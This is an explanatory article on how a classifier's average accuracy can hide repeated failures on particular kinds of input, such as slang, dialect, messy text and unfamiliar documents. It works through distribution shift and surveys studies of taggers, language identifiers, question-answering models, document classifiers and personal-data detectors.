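# Accurate on average, wrong on some inputs: failures of text classifiers on informal writing and of image recognisers at unusual camera angles

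## How average accuracy hides a failing kind of input

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and an image recogniser gives a photograph a label such as "bus" or "chair". Developers collect correctly labelled examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs mostly match those labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand.

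A model can do well on its training data simply by storing the answers, so developers score it on a held-out test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The usual score is accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model gets right, whatever their kind. On MNIST, an old test of reading handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%, and according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) researchers regard it as essentially solved.

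A model can have high average accuracy and still fail repeatedly on one recognisable kind of input. Text classifiers often make mistakes on slang and loose spelling, and image recognisers on objects photographed from odd angles, yet these errors barely lower the average.

Accuracy has another, better-known weakness when one label is much more common than the rest. If 95% of email is legitimate, a filter that lets everything through scores 95% and catches no spam. Researchers therefore report other scores alongside accuracy. Recall is the share of all spam that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged emails that are spam. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low value of either pulls it down. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises recall against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that the model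 gives a random spam email a higher spam score than a random legitimate one. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, gives 1.0 as the value for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

*Towards automated behaviour monitoring in wildlife*, a review of classifiers that label animal behaviour, advises researchers to report precision, recall and F1 separately for each class. This is sound advice, but per-class scores can still hide a failing kind of input, because one class can contain several kinds. For example, recall on "spam" combines spam written like a chat message with spam written like a bank letter, just as accuracy combines all inputs.

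### The average as a weighted sum

A condition, or slice, is a subset of inputs that somebody can describe, such as "messages with slang" or "objects seen from below". Divide a test set into conditions so that every input falls into exactly one of them. Then

average accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where each w is one condition's share of the test set, each a is the model's accuracy on that condition, and the shares add up to 1. The equation is plain bookkeeping. It holds for any model and any such division.

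A hypothetical classifier sorts customer messages. In its test set, 95% of the messages are formal and 5% are informal. It gets 97% of the formal messages right but only 60% of the informal ones, so its average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9515, or 95.15%. If the company then opens a chat window and informal messages grow to 40% of the traffic, the same model's accuracy becomes 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.822, or 82.2%, a drop of about 13 points.

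The problem was already visible in the test results. Of the 10,000 test messages, 9,500 were formal and 500 were informal. The classifier made 285 errors on the formal messages and 200 on the informal ones, so informal messages made up a twentieth of the test set but accounted for about two fifths of the errors.

The average alone isn't enough to work out a model's accuracy on each kind of message. Depending on where its errors fell, the model could get anywhere from 3% to 100% of informal messages right and still score 95.15%. Suppose a rival model gets 96% of formal messages and 79% of informal ones right, which also averages 95.15% on the original test set. If informal messages made up 40% of traffic, the rival would score 89.2%, seven points higher than the first model.

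The smaller a condition's share of the test set, the further its accuracy can fall without much effect on the average. If a condition made up 40% of the test set, its accuracy could not fall below about 88% without pulling the average under 95.15%. Accuracy on a small enough condition could fall to zero, and real datasets contain very small ones. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve datasets, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The smallest group in CivilComments holds 1,003 of 148,304 training comments, or 0.7%. On a test set with the same mix, a model could get every comment in that group wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

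*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns simulated survey respondents, also describes an accuracy figure as a weighted average dominated by its largest groups. It adds that a simulated sample can match a population's mean but be wrong about every subgroup, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Wrong answers cannot cancel out in an accuracy score, so a large condition can hide failures in a small one only by outweighing it.

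In medical imaging, this problem is called "hidden stratification", which *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Oakden-Rayner and colleagues with defining. A model reaches a record overall score but consistently fails on a medically important minority of cases, such as a rare but aggressive cancer subtype.

A model's accuracy can differ widely between groups of inputs. For *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets built around realistic shifts in data, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested a model that labels land use in satellite images as "mall", "school" and so on. It labelled 55.3% of the American images correctly but only 32.8% of the African ones, although its training data included both regions. The model is old now, but a single accuracy figure for all regions would hide a similar gap in a newer one.

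### How the inputs can change

The chat window in the example is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is given later. For an input x with right answer y, p(x) is how often each input turns up, p(y) is how common each answer is, and p(y given x) is how likely each answer is to be right for that input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts shifts by which of these quantities changes. The examples below are illustrative.

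| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | In text | In images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the inputs | p(y given x), the right answer for any given input | A complaint classifier trained on letters starts to receive chat messages | A recogniser trained on daytime photographs goes to work at night |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each answer is | p(x given y), what inputs with that answer are like | A bad batch of deliveries doubles the share of complaints, which read as they always did | A wildlife camera records far more deer in autumn, and the deer look the same |
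| Concept shift | p(y given x), the right answer itself | p(x) can stay as it was | "That's sick" in a review turns from criticism into praise | New medical knowledge moves a kind of skin mark from "harmless" to "suspicious" |

The night-time camera example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), which also gives the example of a label whose definition changes as knowledge advances.

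Informal writing and unusual camera angles mostly involve covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. A bus photographed from below is still a bus, and "wheres my parcel" is as much a complaint as the same question in a formal letter, so a wrong output is clearly the model's error. Slang can also involve some concept shift, because the same words can carry a new meaning.

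The types of shift can also overlap. If complaints are more common in informal messages than in formal ones, a rise in informal traffic also raises the share of complaints, so a covariate shift changes both p(x) and p(y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that some changes meet the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift, and adds an assumption to keep the two apart. It also distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects the whole population, from local covariate shift, which affects only some regions of it. A surge in one style of message, with everything else unchanged, is a local shift.

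Shifts of this kind occur in ordinary use. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 in WildChat, a record of a million user queries sent to OpenAI's models. They sorted the prompts by date, user group and place, then trained small language models on one slice and compared each with a model trained on data that matched the test prompts. Another language model judged which answer was better. On average, the mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. Two equally good models would each lose at most about half. These percentages depend on the judging model's verdicts and do not measure a fall in accuracy.

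For a deployed classifier, the share of each kind of input is much easier to monitor than the model's accuracy on it. A team can count how many messages contain slang, but needs correct labels to find out how many of them the model got right. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that these labels are often late or missing. Teams therefore monitor the inputs, but a shift in the inputs does not show how the model's accuracy has changed. Leest and colleagues add that an apparent shift may come from a fault in the software that prepares the data rather than from a change in the population. A software fault and a population change need different repairs.

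### New proportions and new conditions

The forecast of 82.2% used the model's accuracy on formal and on informal messages, both measured on the old test set. If only the mix of messages changes, those accuracies still hold, and weighting them by the new shares gives the new average. The forecast also assumes that the messages within each group stay similar. Informal messages may contain typing errors this year and dense teenage slang the next, and then 60% is no longer the right accuracy to use for them.

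The formula can't predict the new accuracy when a condition is missing from the old test set. Suppose a recogniser scores 95% on a test set made up entirely of photographs taken at eye level. It is then used in a warehouse where a fifth of the pictures come from a camera near the floor. If it still gets 95% of the eye-level pictures right, its new accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × a, where a is its unknown accuracy on the floor-camera pictures. The result could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, and narrowing that range requires labelled pictures from the floor camera.

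Koh and colleagues make the same distinction in their benchmark. They treat all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, each with its own weight. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the weights differ. In domain generalisation, the test domains are new, as when developers train a tumour detector on slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when a domain is very rare in training. Yang and colleagues describe a case that corresponds to domain generalisation, called attribute generalisation, in which some attributes have no training data. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods and found that existing methods improve results on some types of shift but not on others.

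One method splits a measured drop into parts that call for different remedies. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Call the West Virginia data P and the Maryland data Q, and let R(x) be the model's average error on people with characteristics x, written R_P with West Virginia's outcomes and R_Q with Maryland's. Cai and colleagues then construct a shared population S, weighted towards people who are common in both states. The rise in error from P to Q is the sum of these differences:

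- the average of R_P over S, minus its average over P
- the average of R_Q over S, minus the average of R_P over S
- the average of R_Q over Q, minus its average over S

If the first difference is large, Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model already did poorly on in West Virginia, and giving them more weight in training may help. A large second difference points to concept shift, meaning that people with the same characteristics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia. The model then needs fresh labels or better information about each person. If the last difference is large, Maryland has people who were rare or missing in West Virginia, and someone has to collect data on them. To build S, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which state a record comes from, and they count as shared the records it cannot confidently assign to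 either state. They concede that the boundary between the first and last differences is somewhat arbitrary, a problem Koh and colleagues also had with rare domains.

Reweighting an average doesn't change the accuracies being averaged. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated shoppers. If a panel has too many young city-dwellers, reweighting corrects their share of the forecast, but it doesn't correct the error if the simulation also exaggerates how much they want to buy. Similarly, recomputing the message classifier's average for a 40% informal mix gives the correct figure for that mix, 82.2%, but the model is still wrong on two in five informal messages.

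### Systematic error, random error and deception

Average accuracy does not distinguish random errors, which come and go between attempts, from systematic errors, which recur. *Grouping the Stochastic Machine* (2026) reports a run in which the language model Opus 4.8 attempted six programming tasks, five times each. It passed five tasks every time and failed the sixth every time, for an accuracy of 0.833. A model that failed one attempt in six at random, on any task, would have the same expected accuracy, but a developer could do little about its failures except try again. The repeated failure on the sixth task had a single cause, a number type too narrow for the values it had to hold, and adding one rule fixed it.

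Repeating a question does not remove systematic errors. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested twelve models on 1,700 questions, asking each question eight times with the candidate answers reordered. Depending on the model, 12.1% to 27.0% of the questions got the same wrong answer all eight times. Asking several different models may not help either. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905.

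Hägele and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from one sample to the next, and report variance as a share of the total. For multiple-choice questions, this share is roughly (1 − m) / (1 − g), where m is the fraction of samples with the model's most common answer and g is the fraction with the correct one. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, while models that are right 90% and 99% of the time both score 1. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that the ratio climbs towards 1 as accuracy improves, even when the model changes its answer less often.

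The failures discussed here are systematic in that errors are concentrated among inputs that share a describable property, and a new input with that property is more likely than most to be misclassified. Repeated errors on a single input are too weak a test for this, because an ordinary classifier with fixed settings usually returns the same label for the same input, so nearly all its errors repeat. If a model's error rate is the same under every describable condition, its accuracy is limited, but users can't predict which kinds of input it is more likely to get wrong. A condition with few test examples can also have a high error rate by chance, so statistics are needed to rule that out.

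Deliberate deception is a separate problem. Someone who wants to get past a filter can try spellings such as "fr33 m0ney" until one works, and image researchers have shown that tiny, calculated changes to a picture can change a recogniser's output. *BREEDS* (2020), a benchmark for subpopulations missing from training, lists adversarial corruption of inputs separately from changes in the frequency of subpopulations. A teenager may type "fr33" with no filter in mind, but that spelling does not depend on where the model is weak, so a company can measure the share of such messages and put it into the weighted sum. An attacker sends more of whatever gets through, so the shares change in response to the model's errors, and a forecast based on last month's mix can fail as soon as the attacker finds a new weakness.

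## Classifiers trained on edited text and formal documents

Researchers were measuring failures on informal writing well before large language models became common. The results below date from 2011 to 2022 and come from programs trained on newspapers, encyclopedias and old business records. The programs' scores don't show how well current language models perform, but many of the programs were simple enough that researchers could trace individual errors to a cause.

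### Part-of-speech taggers on tweets

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Other programs use these labels, so the tagger's mistakes affect them too. Developers usually trained taggers on newswire, such as Wall Street Journal articles. In *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets*, Derczynski, Maynard and colleagues (2014) ran the Stanford tagger on newspaper text and on tweets, then ran a version retrained on tweets.

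| Training text | Test text | Words tagged correctly | Sentences with no error | Unknown words tagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | Newswire | 97.3% | 56.8% | 90.5% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 73.6% | 4.2% | 26.6% |
| Tweets | Tweets | 88.7% | 20.3% | 72.1% |

Unknown words are those missing from the training text. The newswire tagger handled them well in newspapers, probably because a new word there is often a capitalised name or has a regular ending. In tweets it got only about a quarter of them right. The test sample had only 2,242 words, but the sampling error is about two percentage points either way, far less than the 24-point fall in accuracy. The accuracy of the Brill tagger, an older program that works differently, fell by a similar amount, from 93.9% to 70.5%.

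*Part-of-Speech Tagging for Twitter* (2011) had already reported accuracy near 90% for a tagger built for tweets, but it used its own set of labels, so the figure is not strictly comparable with those above. Among the taggers that Derczynski and colleagues compared, every one with tweets in its training data beat every one without them. The best reached 90.4%, still about seven points below the newswire result.

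### English taken for Portuguese

Language identification happens even earlier in processing. An analyst who wants English speakers' opinions of a product may discard every message that a program marks as non-English, so nobody sees the English messages it mislabelled.

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, tested language identification on African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that millions of Americans speak. They matched 59.2 million tweets from 2013 to census data on the neighbourhoods where people had sent them, and used a statistical model to find language associated with mostly black or mostly white neighbourhoods. The groups describe the language of a tweet and do not establish the race of its author. A popular program, langid.py, marked 13.2% of the tweets in the African American group as non-English,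 against 7.6% in the white group. Twitter's own identifier also marked a larger share of the African American group as non-English. Blodgett and colleagues read 300 of the tweets that the programs had rejected, and only three were unambiguously in another language.

Since both groups of tweets are informal, informality alone can't explain the difference between them. Of the words most strongly tied to the African American group, 79.1% were missing from a large dictionary, compared with 58.2% for the white group. A parser, which works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other, also did worse on the African American group's tweets. It recovered 64.0% of the relations that Blodgett and colleagues checked in those tweets, compared with 80.4% in the white group's. That test used only 100 tweets from each group, but the gap was about five times its standard error.

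Message length could distort such comparisons, because the language of short messages is harder to identify and the two groups' messages differ in length. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) therefore sorted tweets into four length bands, drew 2,500 from each group in each band, and ran four identifiers on them. Among tweets of five words or fewer, the gap between the groups in the share recognised as English ranged from 2.8 points for langid.py to 19.7 for Twitter's identifier, which recognised 73.7% of the white group's tweets and 54.0% of the African American group's. Relying on Twitter's labels would therefore undercount the African American group's short messages by 27% relative to the white group's. The gaps mostly shrank as messages grew longer, and on tweets of more than 15 words Twitter's identifier did slightly better on the African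 American group. However, 41.7% of that group's messages had five words or fewer.

The errors have a traceable cause in langid.py, which relies on short sequences of characters. To compare two languages, a and b, it adds up evidence like this:

log-odds of a over b = log(P(a) / P(b)) + the sum, over every sequence in the text, of log(P(sequence given a) / P(sequence given b))

P(a) is how common language a is before the program processes the text. Each sequence then pushes the total towards the language in which it is more common. In *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting*, Handler, Blodgett and O'Connor (2016) coloured each character by how it pushed the total. The slang term "lmao" ends in "ao", a common Portuguese ending, and the "nna" in "gonna" and "finna" pushed the total towards Irish Gaelic. ("Finna", from "fixing to", means "about to".) In a long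 text, hundreds of other sequences would outweigh these. A short message may contain only a few sequences that the program has weights for, so one of them can determine the answer, sometimes with high confidence. Two English tweets that Blodgett and O'Connor give as examples were classified as Danish, each with more than 99.9% confidence.

Ordinary conversation can also be unfamiliar to classifiers trained on edited text. Widdows and Brew (2021), in *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier*, note that "yes" and "thanks" each appear in more than 1.5% of the customer-service messages they studied, yet neither is among the 5,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. They trained a standard classifier on Wikipedia in 22 languages, and its F1, averaged over the languages, fell from 90.9% on Wikipedia text to 77.7% on tweets. Their own method scores each word by its rank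 in a frequency list, which gives common words such as "here" and "now" a lot of weight. Its F1 fell only from 93.1% to 90.6%, which suggests that the method matters as well as the training text.

Blodgett and colleagues also tested a fix. Their model of tweet language checked every message that langid.py rejected and could reverse the decision. The share of messages in the African American group accepted as English rose from 80.1% to 99.5%, close to the white group's 99.9%. Part of this gain came from how the test messages were chosen, since the same model had selected them for their resemblance to the language it had been trained on. On a general sample of American tweets not selected this way, the share rose from 88.0% to 93.4%.

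### One message, step by step

Suppose a concert hall uses a classifier trained on edited reviews to sort its feedback into praise and complaints, and someone writes "lol daves beats r sick finna go again". A simple classifier can use the same kind of sum as langid.py, but with whole words instead of character sequences. A word's weight is positive if the word was more common in praise and negative if it was more common in complaints.

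In an edited review, "excellent" might have a weight of +2, enough to decide the classification. Here, four of the eight words ("lol", "daves", "r" and "finna") have no weight because they never occurred in training. "Beats" and "go" are neutral. "Again" might have a weight of +0.5, since satisfied people talk about returning. "Sick" is praise here, but its weight might be −1.5 because in edited reviews it usually described food poisoning. If praise and complaints are equally common, the total is −1, which corresponds to a 27% chance of praise, so the classifier labels the message a complaint.

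Later neural models rarely discard an unknown word. Instead, they use a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed list, to split the word into several pieces. *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) examines this in BERT, a language model from 2018 trained on Wikipedia and books. BERT's tokeniser cuts "lol" into "lo" and "l", which also appear in many unrelated words and so give the model little information about laughter. Variant spellings make the problem worse, because "wassup", "wazzzup" and "sup" all become different pieces. "Sick", by contrast, is an everyday word that is difficult because it has two senses. BERT adjusts its reading of a word to the words around it, so "beats" could help, but several of the other nearby words in this message are also split into pieces.

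Keeping slang words whole does not always make a classifier more accurate. Kolla and colleagues added slang words to the tokeniser of a BERT-type model trained on about 873 million tweets, so that the model treated each as a whole word. Accuracy fell on all three tasks, from 70.4% to 68.5% in judging sentiment, from 82.4% to 79.4% in detecting hate speech and from 79.7% to 75.8% in detecting offensive language. A whole word still has to appear often enough in training for a model to learn how people use it, and many slang words were rare in their data.

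The missing capital and apostrophe in "daves" also affect named entity recognition, the task of picking out the names of people, places and organisations. When Derczynski and colleagues changed newswire text to all lower case, one program's precision fell from 89.2% to 81.7% and its recall from 88.5% to 4.1%, meaning it missed nearly every name. Lower-case names were less common in real tweets than in this test, at between 6% and 17% of names depending on the collection, compared with 1.1% in unaltered newswire.

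In a second experiment, Derczynski and colleagues kept the capitals and changed random letters until only 58.3% of the words were in a dictionary, a lower share than in any of their tweet collections. Precision and recall each fell by about four points. For finding names, losing capitals was therefore potentially far more damaging than misspelling, though this may not hold for other tasks. The experiments did not vary punctuation separately. In the concert message, there is no full stop after "sick", so a program has to infer that a new sentence begins at "finna".

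Correcting the text beforehand did little to improve name finding. The better of two automatic correction methods raised F1 from 49.1% to 49.3%. Correction also introduced errors, such as changing "untalented" to "talented" and the disease name in "She has Huntington's" to "Huntingdon's".

The same weaknesses affect filters for toxic language, where insults are often slang. Kolla and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with the model trained on tweets. F1 was 0.743 for BERT and 0.802 for the tweet model on hate speech, and 0.495 and 0.675 on offensive language. Toxicity is also harder to score than language identification, because people disagree more about whether a tweet is offensive than about whether it is in English. Kolla and colleagues list such disagreements among the sources of error. The gaps that Blogett and colleagues found between dialects therefore do not transfer directly to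 toxicity filters. A filter can learn a bias against a dialect from the people who label its training data, even if its tokeniser handles every word.

### The same kind of questions on four kinds of text

Newswire and tweets differ in many ways, including length and often who labelled them. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, kept most of these factors fixed. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. SQuAD's F1 score measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a human answer, unlike the F1 used for classifiers.

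Miller and colleagues repeated the original procedure for making SQuAD on four new sources: Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They gave the paid question writers the same instructions and interface, and matched the passage lengths. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new sets, with the original settings. As a human baseline, they answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 with feedback.

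| New test set | Questions | Average fall in F1, models | Fall in F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Models did almost as well on the new Wikipedia set as on the old test, so years of competition on one leaderboard had not inflated their scores by much, and small differences in how the new questions were made had little effect. Most of the fall on Reddit and Amazon must therefore come from the change of text. People lost about three points on those two sets, but they lost nearly as much on the new Wikipedia questions, where the style had not changed.

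Stronger models generally lost fewer points. BiDAF, an early model, fell 21 points, from 77.2 on the original test to 56.2 on Amazon, while BERT fell from 92.7 to 80.8. Across all the models, each extra point on the original test was associated with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon, so the gap narrowed as models improved. It was still wide for XLNet, the leading model, which matched the human score of 95.1 on the original test but scored 81.7 on Amazon, where people scored 92.1.

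Reddit posts and product reviews differ from Wikipedia in topic as well as style, and Miller and colleagues did not separate the two. They did test whether the new sets contained more questions of a difficult type. Reweighting the models' scores to match the new mix of answer types, as in the forecast for the message classifier, predicted only a small fraction of the fall in scores. Reweighting by how much a question's grammar differed from that of its answer sentence also explained little, and reweighting by the kind of reasoning required explained almost nothing. That last result is surprising, because about 20% of the Reddit questions and 19% of the Amazon ones needed outside knowledge to connect different wordings, compared with 8% in SQuAD.

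The results suggest that informal writing lowers the models' scores, but they do not prove it. The New York Times also covers different subjects from Wikipedia, but its text is edited, and models lost only 3.8 points there. Reddit covers a wide range of subjects and the Amazon reviews cover one product category, yet both caused large losses. Their most obvious shared feature is unedited, personal writing. Topic could still contribute, for example through the names of kitchen gadgets. A cleaner test would be to rewrite each Reddit passage in edited prose, keeping its facts and questions, and compare the models' scores on the two versions.

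Training on more varied text helped some models. Miller and colleagues tested competition entries trained on six question-answering datasets. The best entry, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon. Many of the others were no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone, and every entry scored well below humans.

### Document classifiers outside the tobacco archive

Document classifiers sort whole pages by type, such as invoice, letter or form. Researchers usually test them on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. The pages come from a tobacco-industry archive made public through lawsuits. None is later than 2006, and many show marks from old scanners. Because the test pages come from the same archive as the training pages, a high score doesn't show how well a classifier would handle a recent invoice from another industry.

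*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) introduced two further test sets, built from web searches and from DocumentCloud, a public repository of mostly government and legal documents. RVL-CDIP-N has 1,002 documents that belong to the 16 known categories but come from new sources, many of them recent and never on paper. RVL-CDIP-O has 3,415 documents of types outside those categories, including sheet music, timelines and court documents.

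Larson and colleagues ran six models on both sets. The first four in the table below are convolutional networks, an older design of image recogniser. LayoutLMv2 also uses the words on the page and their positions, and DiT is a newer image model. The last two columns give AUROC, which here is the chance that a model is more confident about a random document of a known type than about a random one of an unknown type.

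| Model | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, RVL-CDIP-N | AUROC, original test set against unknown types | AUROC, RVL-CDIP-N against unknown types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.5% | 66.8% | 0.881 | 0.649 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 59.8% | 0.849 | 0.581 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.1% | 60.2% | 0.838 | 0.592 |
| AlexNet | 88.5% | 56.7% | 0.871 | 0.620 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 88.7% | 55.6% | 0.842 | 0.620 |
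| DiT | 93.3% | 78.6% | 0.894 | 0.728 |

Every model lost at least 14 points of accuracy on documents of known types from new sources. LayoutLMv2 lost the most, 33 points, even though it reads the words in a document. It had also scored below its published result on the original test, possibly because Larson and colleagues used different software to turn the scans into text. The new documents differ from the old in industry, age and format, so the accuracy figures can't be used to tell which difference caused the drop. Larson and colleagues tested one possible cause, that the models had come to depend on scanner marks, by adding artificial marks to the new pages. There was no clear trend across the six models, and DiT's accuracy fell further, to 70.6%.

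Accuracy makes no sense for RVL-CDIP-O, because none of the 16 answers is right and the proper response is to decline to answer. These models have no way to decline. A model computes a raw score z for each category and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of category i = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z₁₆)

A document classifier picks the category with the highest probability, so even a page of sheet music gets a business label. DiT labelled one out-of-category document "email" with 91% confidence. The usual workaround is to reject any document whose highest probability falls below a set threshold.

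Larson and colleagues also tried another measure of confidence, the energy score, which in its simplest form is the logarithm of that fraction's denominator. With two categories, raw scores of 2 and 0 give a largest share of 88%, and so do raw scores of 10 and 8, but the energy scores are 2.1 and 10.1. Unlike the shares, the energy score reflects the overall strength of the evidence. It helped only some of the models. In the harder comparison, between known types from new sources and unknown types, it raised DiT's result from 0.728 to 0.753 and lowered ResNet-50's from 0.581 to 0.554, where 0.5 is guessing.

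RVL-CDIP-N tests whether a model still recognises an invoice that looks unlike its training examples, while RVL-CDIP-O tests whether its confidence drops when no label fits. Raising the confidence threshold rejects more sheet music, which fits no label, but it also rejects more genuine invoices from new sources, because the models gave many documents in both sets similar confidence.

An earlier text-only study, *Exploring Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classifiers Trained on Tobacco-3482 and RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Singh and colleagues, 2021), trained one version of MobileBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on RVL-CDIP and another on Tobacco-3482, a much smaller collection from the same archive. It then tested both on documents from 2010 to 2021 that were unrelated to tobacco. The version trained on Tobacco-3482 fell from 100% to 44.3% on résumés and from 89.5% to 30.0% on news articles.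 The version trained on RVL-CDIP fell only from 96.0% to 88.0% and from 76.8% to 73.3%, and on forms it rose from 70.8% to 90.7%. The larger training set probably explains most of the difference. The rise on forms may have occurred because the new documents contained clean digital text, while the old ones had gone through scanning and character recognition.

Some of these test sets were very small, with 30 news articles and 26 invoices, so a few documents can move a score by many points. The results still show that a classifier can fail under narrow conditions. The version trained on Tobacco-3482 correctly classified 44.3% of the short company résumés but 94.0% of the long academic-style CVs, which Larson and colleagues had put in the same category. When they deleted the word "invoice" from the new invoices, the accuracy of the RVL-CDIP version fell from 69.2% to 46.2%, a difference of six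 documents.

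## Language models reading informal writing

Large language models are trained on a wider range of text than the taggers and classifiers in the last section were. In pretraining, the first stage of their development, they learn to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. That collection includes forum posts, product reviews and misspelled comments, so their training data already contains slang and missing apostrophes.

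Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that pretraining has made misspellings much less harmful, but language models still lose accuracy on informal writing. The loss varies with the model and the task. Several of the studies also changed more than the style of the text, so the losses they report can't all be attributed to style.

### Personal data in messy text

Companies use detectors to find and remove personal data, such as names, addresses and card numbers, from documents before storing or sharing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared three common kinds of detector. The first, spaCy, is trained on labelled text and labels each word from its context. The second, Microsoft's Presidio, matches patterns to find data with a fixed format, such as social security numbers, and by default takes names and places from spaCy. The third, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is a small language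 model with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Zafar and Nowaczyk described the types of data to it in a prompt and asked it to list any it found, without giving examples.

Zafar and Nowaczyk built a clean test set of 100 well-punctuated texts by filling 10 sentence templates with invented names, addresses and numbers. These texts contain 350 pieces of personal data. The messy test set has 560 texts and 2,330 pieces of personal data. It covers seven categories: run-on text, conversational tone, abbreviations, typing errors, English mixed with another language, several types of data in one message, and ambiguous names, such as a manager called Alexa who works at Amazon. Each category has eight templates, which they filled ten times.

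A piece of data counted as found if the detector marked at least part of it and gave it the right type. Each detector's scores cover only the types it fully supports (names and places for spaCy), so they show how much worse each detector did on messy text but are a poor guide to which detector is best.

| Detector | F1, clean | F1, messy | Location recall, clean | Location recall, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
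| spaCy | 0.755 | 0.691 | 0.725 | 0.457 |
| Presidio | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.921 | 0.848 | 0.938 | 0.471 |

Recall fell much more on places than on average. spaCy's recall on people's names fell only from 0.967 to 0.951, so places account for nearly all of its loss. Presidio's location figures match spaCy's because they come from the same component, so the table's three detectors give only two independent results for places.

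The language model had its clearest advantage on text with typing errors, where its F1 was 0.869, compared with 0.659 for Presidio and 0.522 for spaCy. Zafar and Nowaczyk think its pretraining data contained many misspelled words. Conversational tone by itself did little harm to spaCy, which scored 0.770 on conversational texts and 0.755 on the clean set. Qwen scored 0.833 on the conversational texts but sometimes returned an empty list for a very casual message, including one that began "lmao yeah so" and contained a name and an email address.

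Qwen's recall on card numbers fell from 1.000 to 0.543, because it often labelled 16-digit card numbers as social security numbers, which have nine digits. Presidio's recall on card numbers fell from 0.900 to 0.700, but it found every social security number and every IP address in both sets. Qwen found 92.2% and 86.3% of those, respectively, in the messy texts. In 14 of the 560 messy texts, Qwen's output had a broken format that a program could not read.

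Some of Qwen's errors would matter less in practice than they do in the scoring. A company that removes everything the detector marks would still remove a card number with the wrong label, and many of the towns counted as missed. In "i live at 6766 Felicia Shore Apt. 512 Ricebury", Qwen marked the whole string as an address, which counted as a missed location although the town would have been removed with the rest. Zafar and Nowaczyk conclude that Qwen fails to detect 21.3% of the personal data in messy text, but that figure includes data that it found and mislabelled. On the other hand, their scoring is lenient in giving a detector full credit for marking half of a name.

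The town names are also a problem. Faker, the program that supplied the data, invents names such as "Kellieborough" and "Salaston", which no detector can have seen in training, and others such as "East David", which spaCy and Presidio often labelled as people. Recall on real messages would probably be higher than 0.46, since a detector might recognise a real town such as Boston without help from the sentence. But the invented names can't explain the whole fall, because the clean set used names from the same program and spaCy found 72.5% of them. The invented names and the messy writing probably work together, because a detector that doesn't know a name depends on punctuation and sentence structure, which the messy templates remove.

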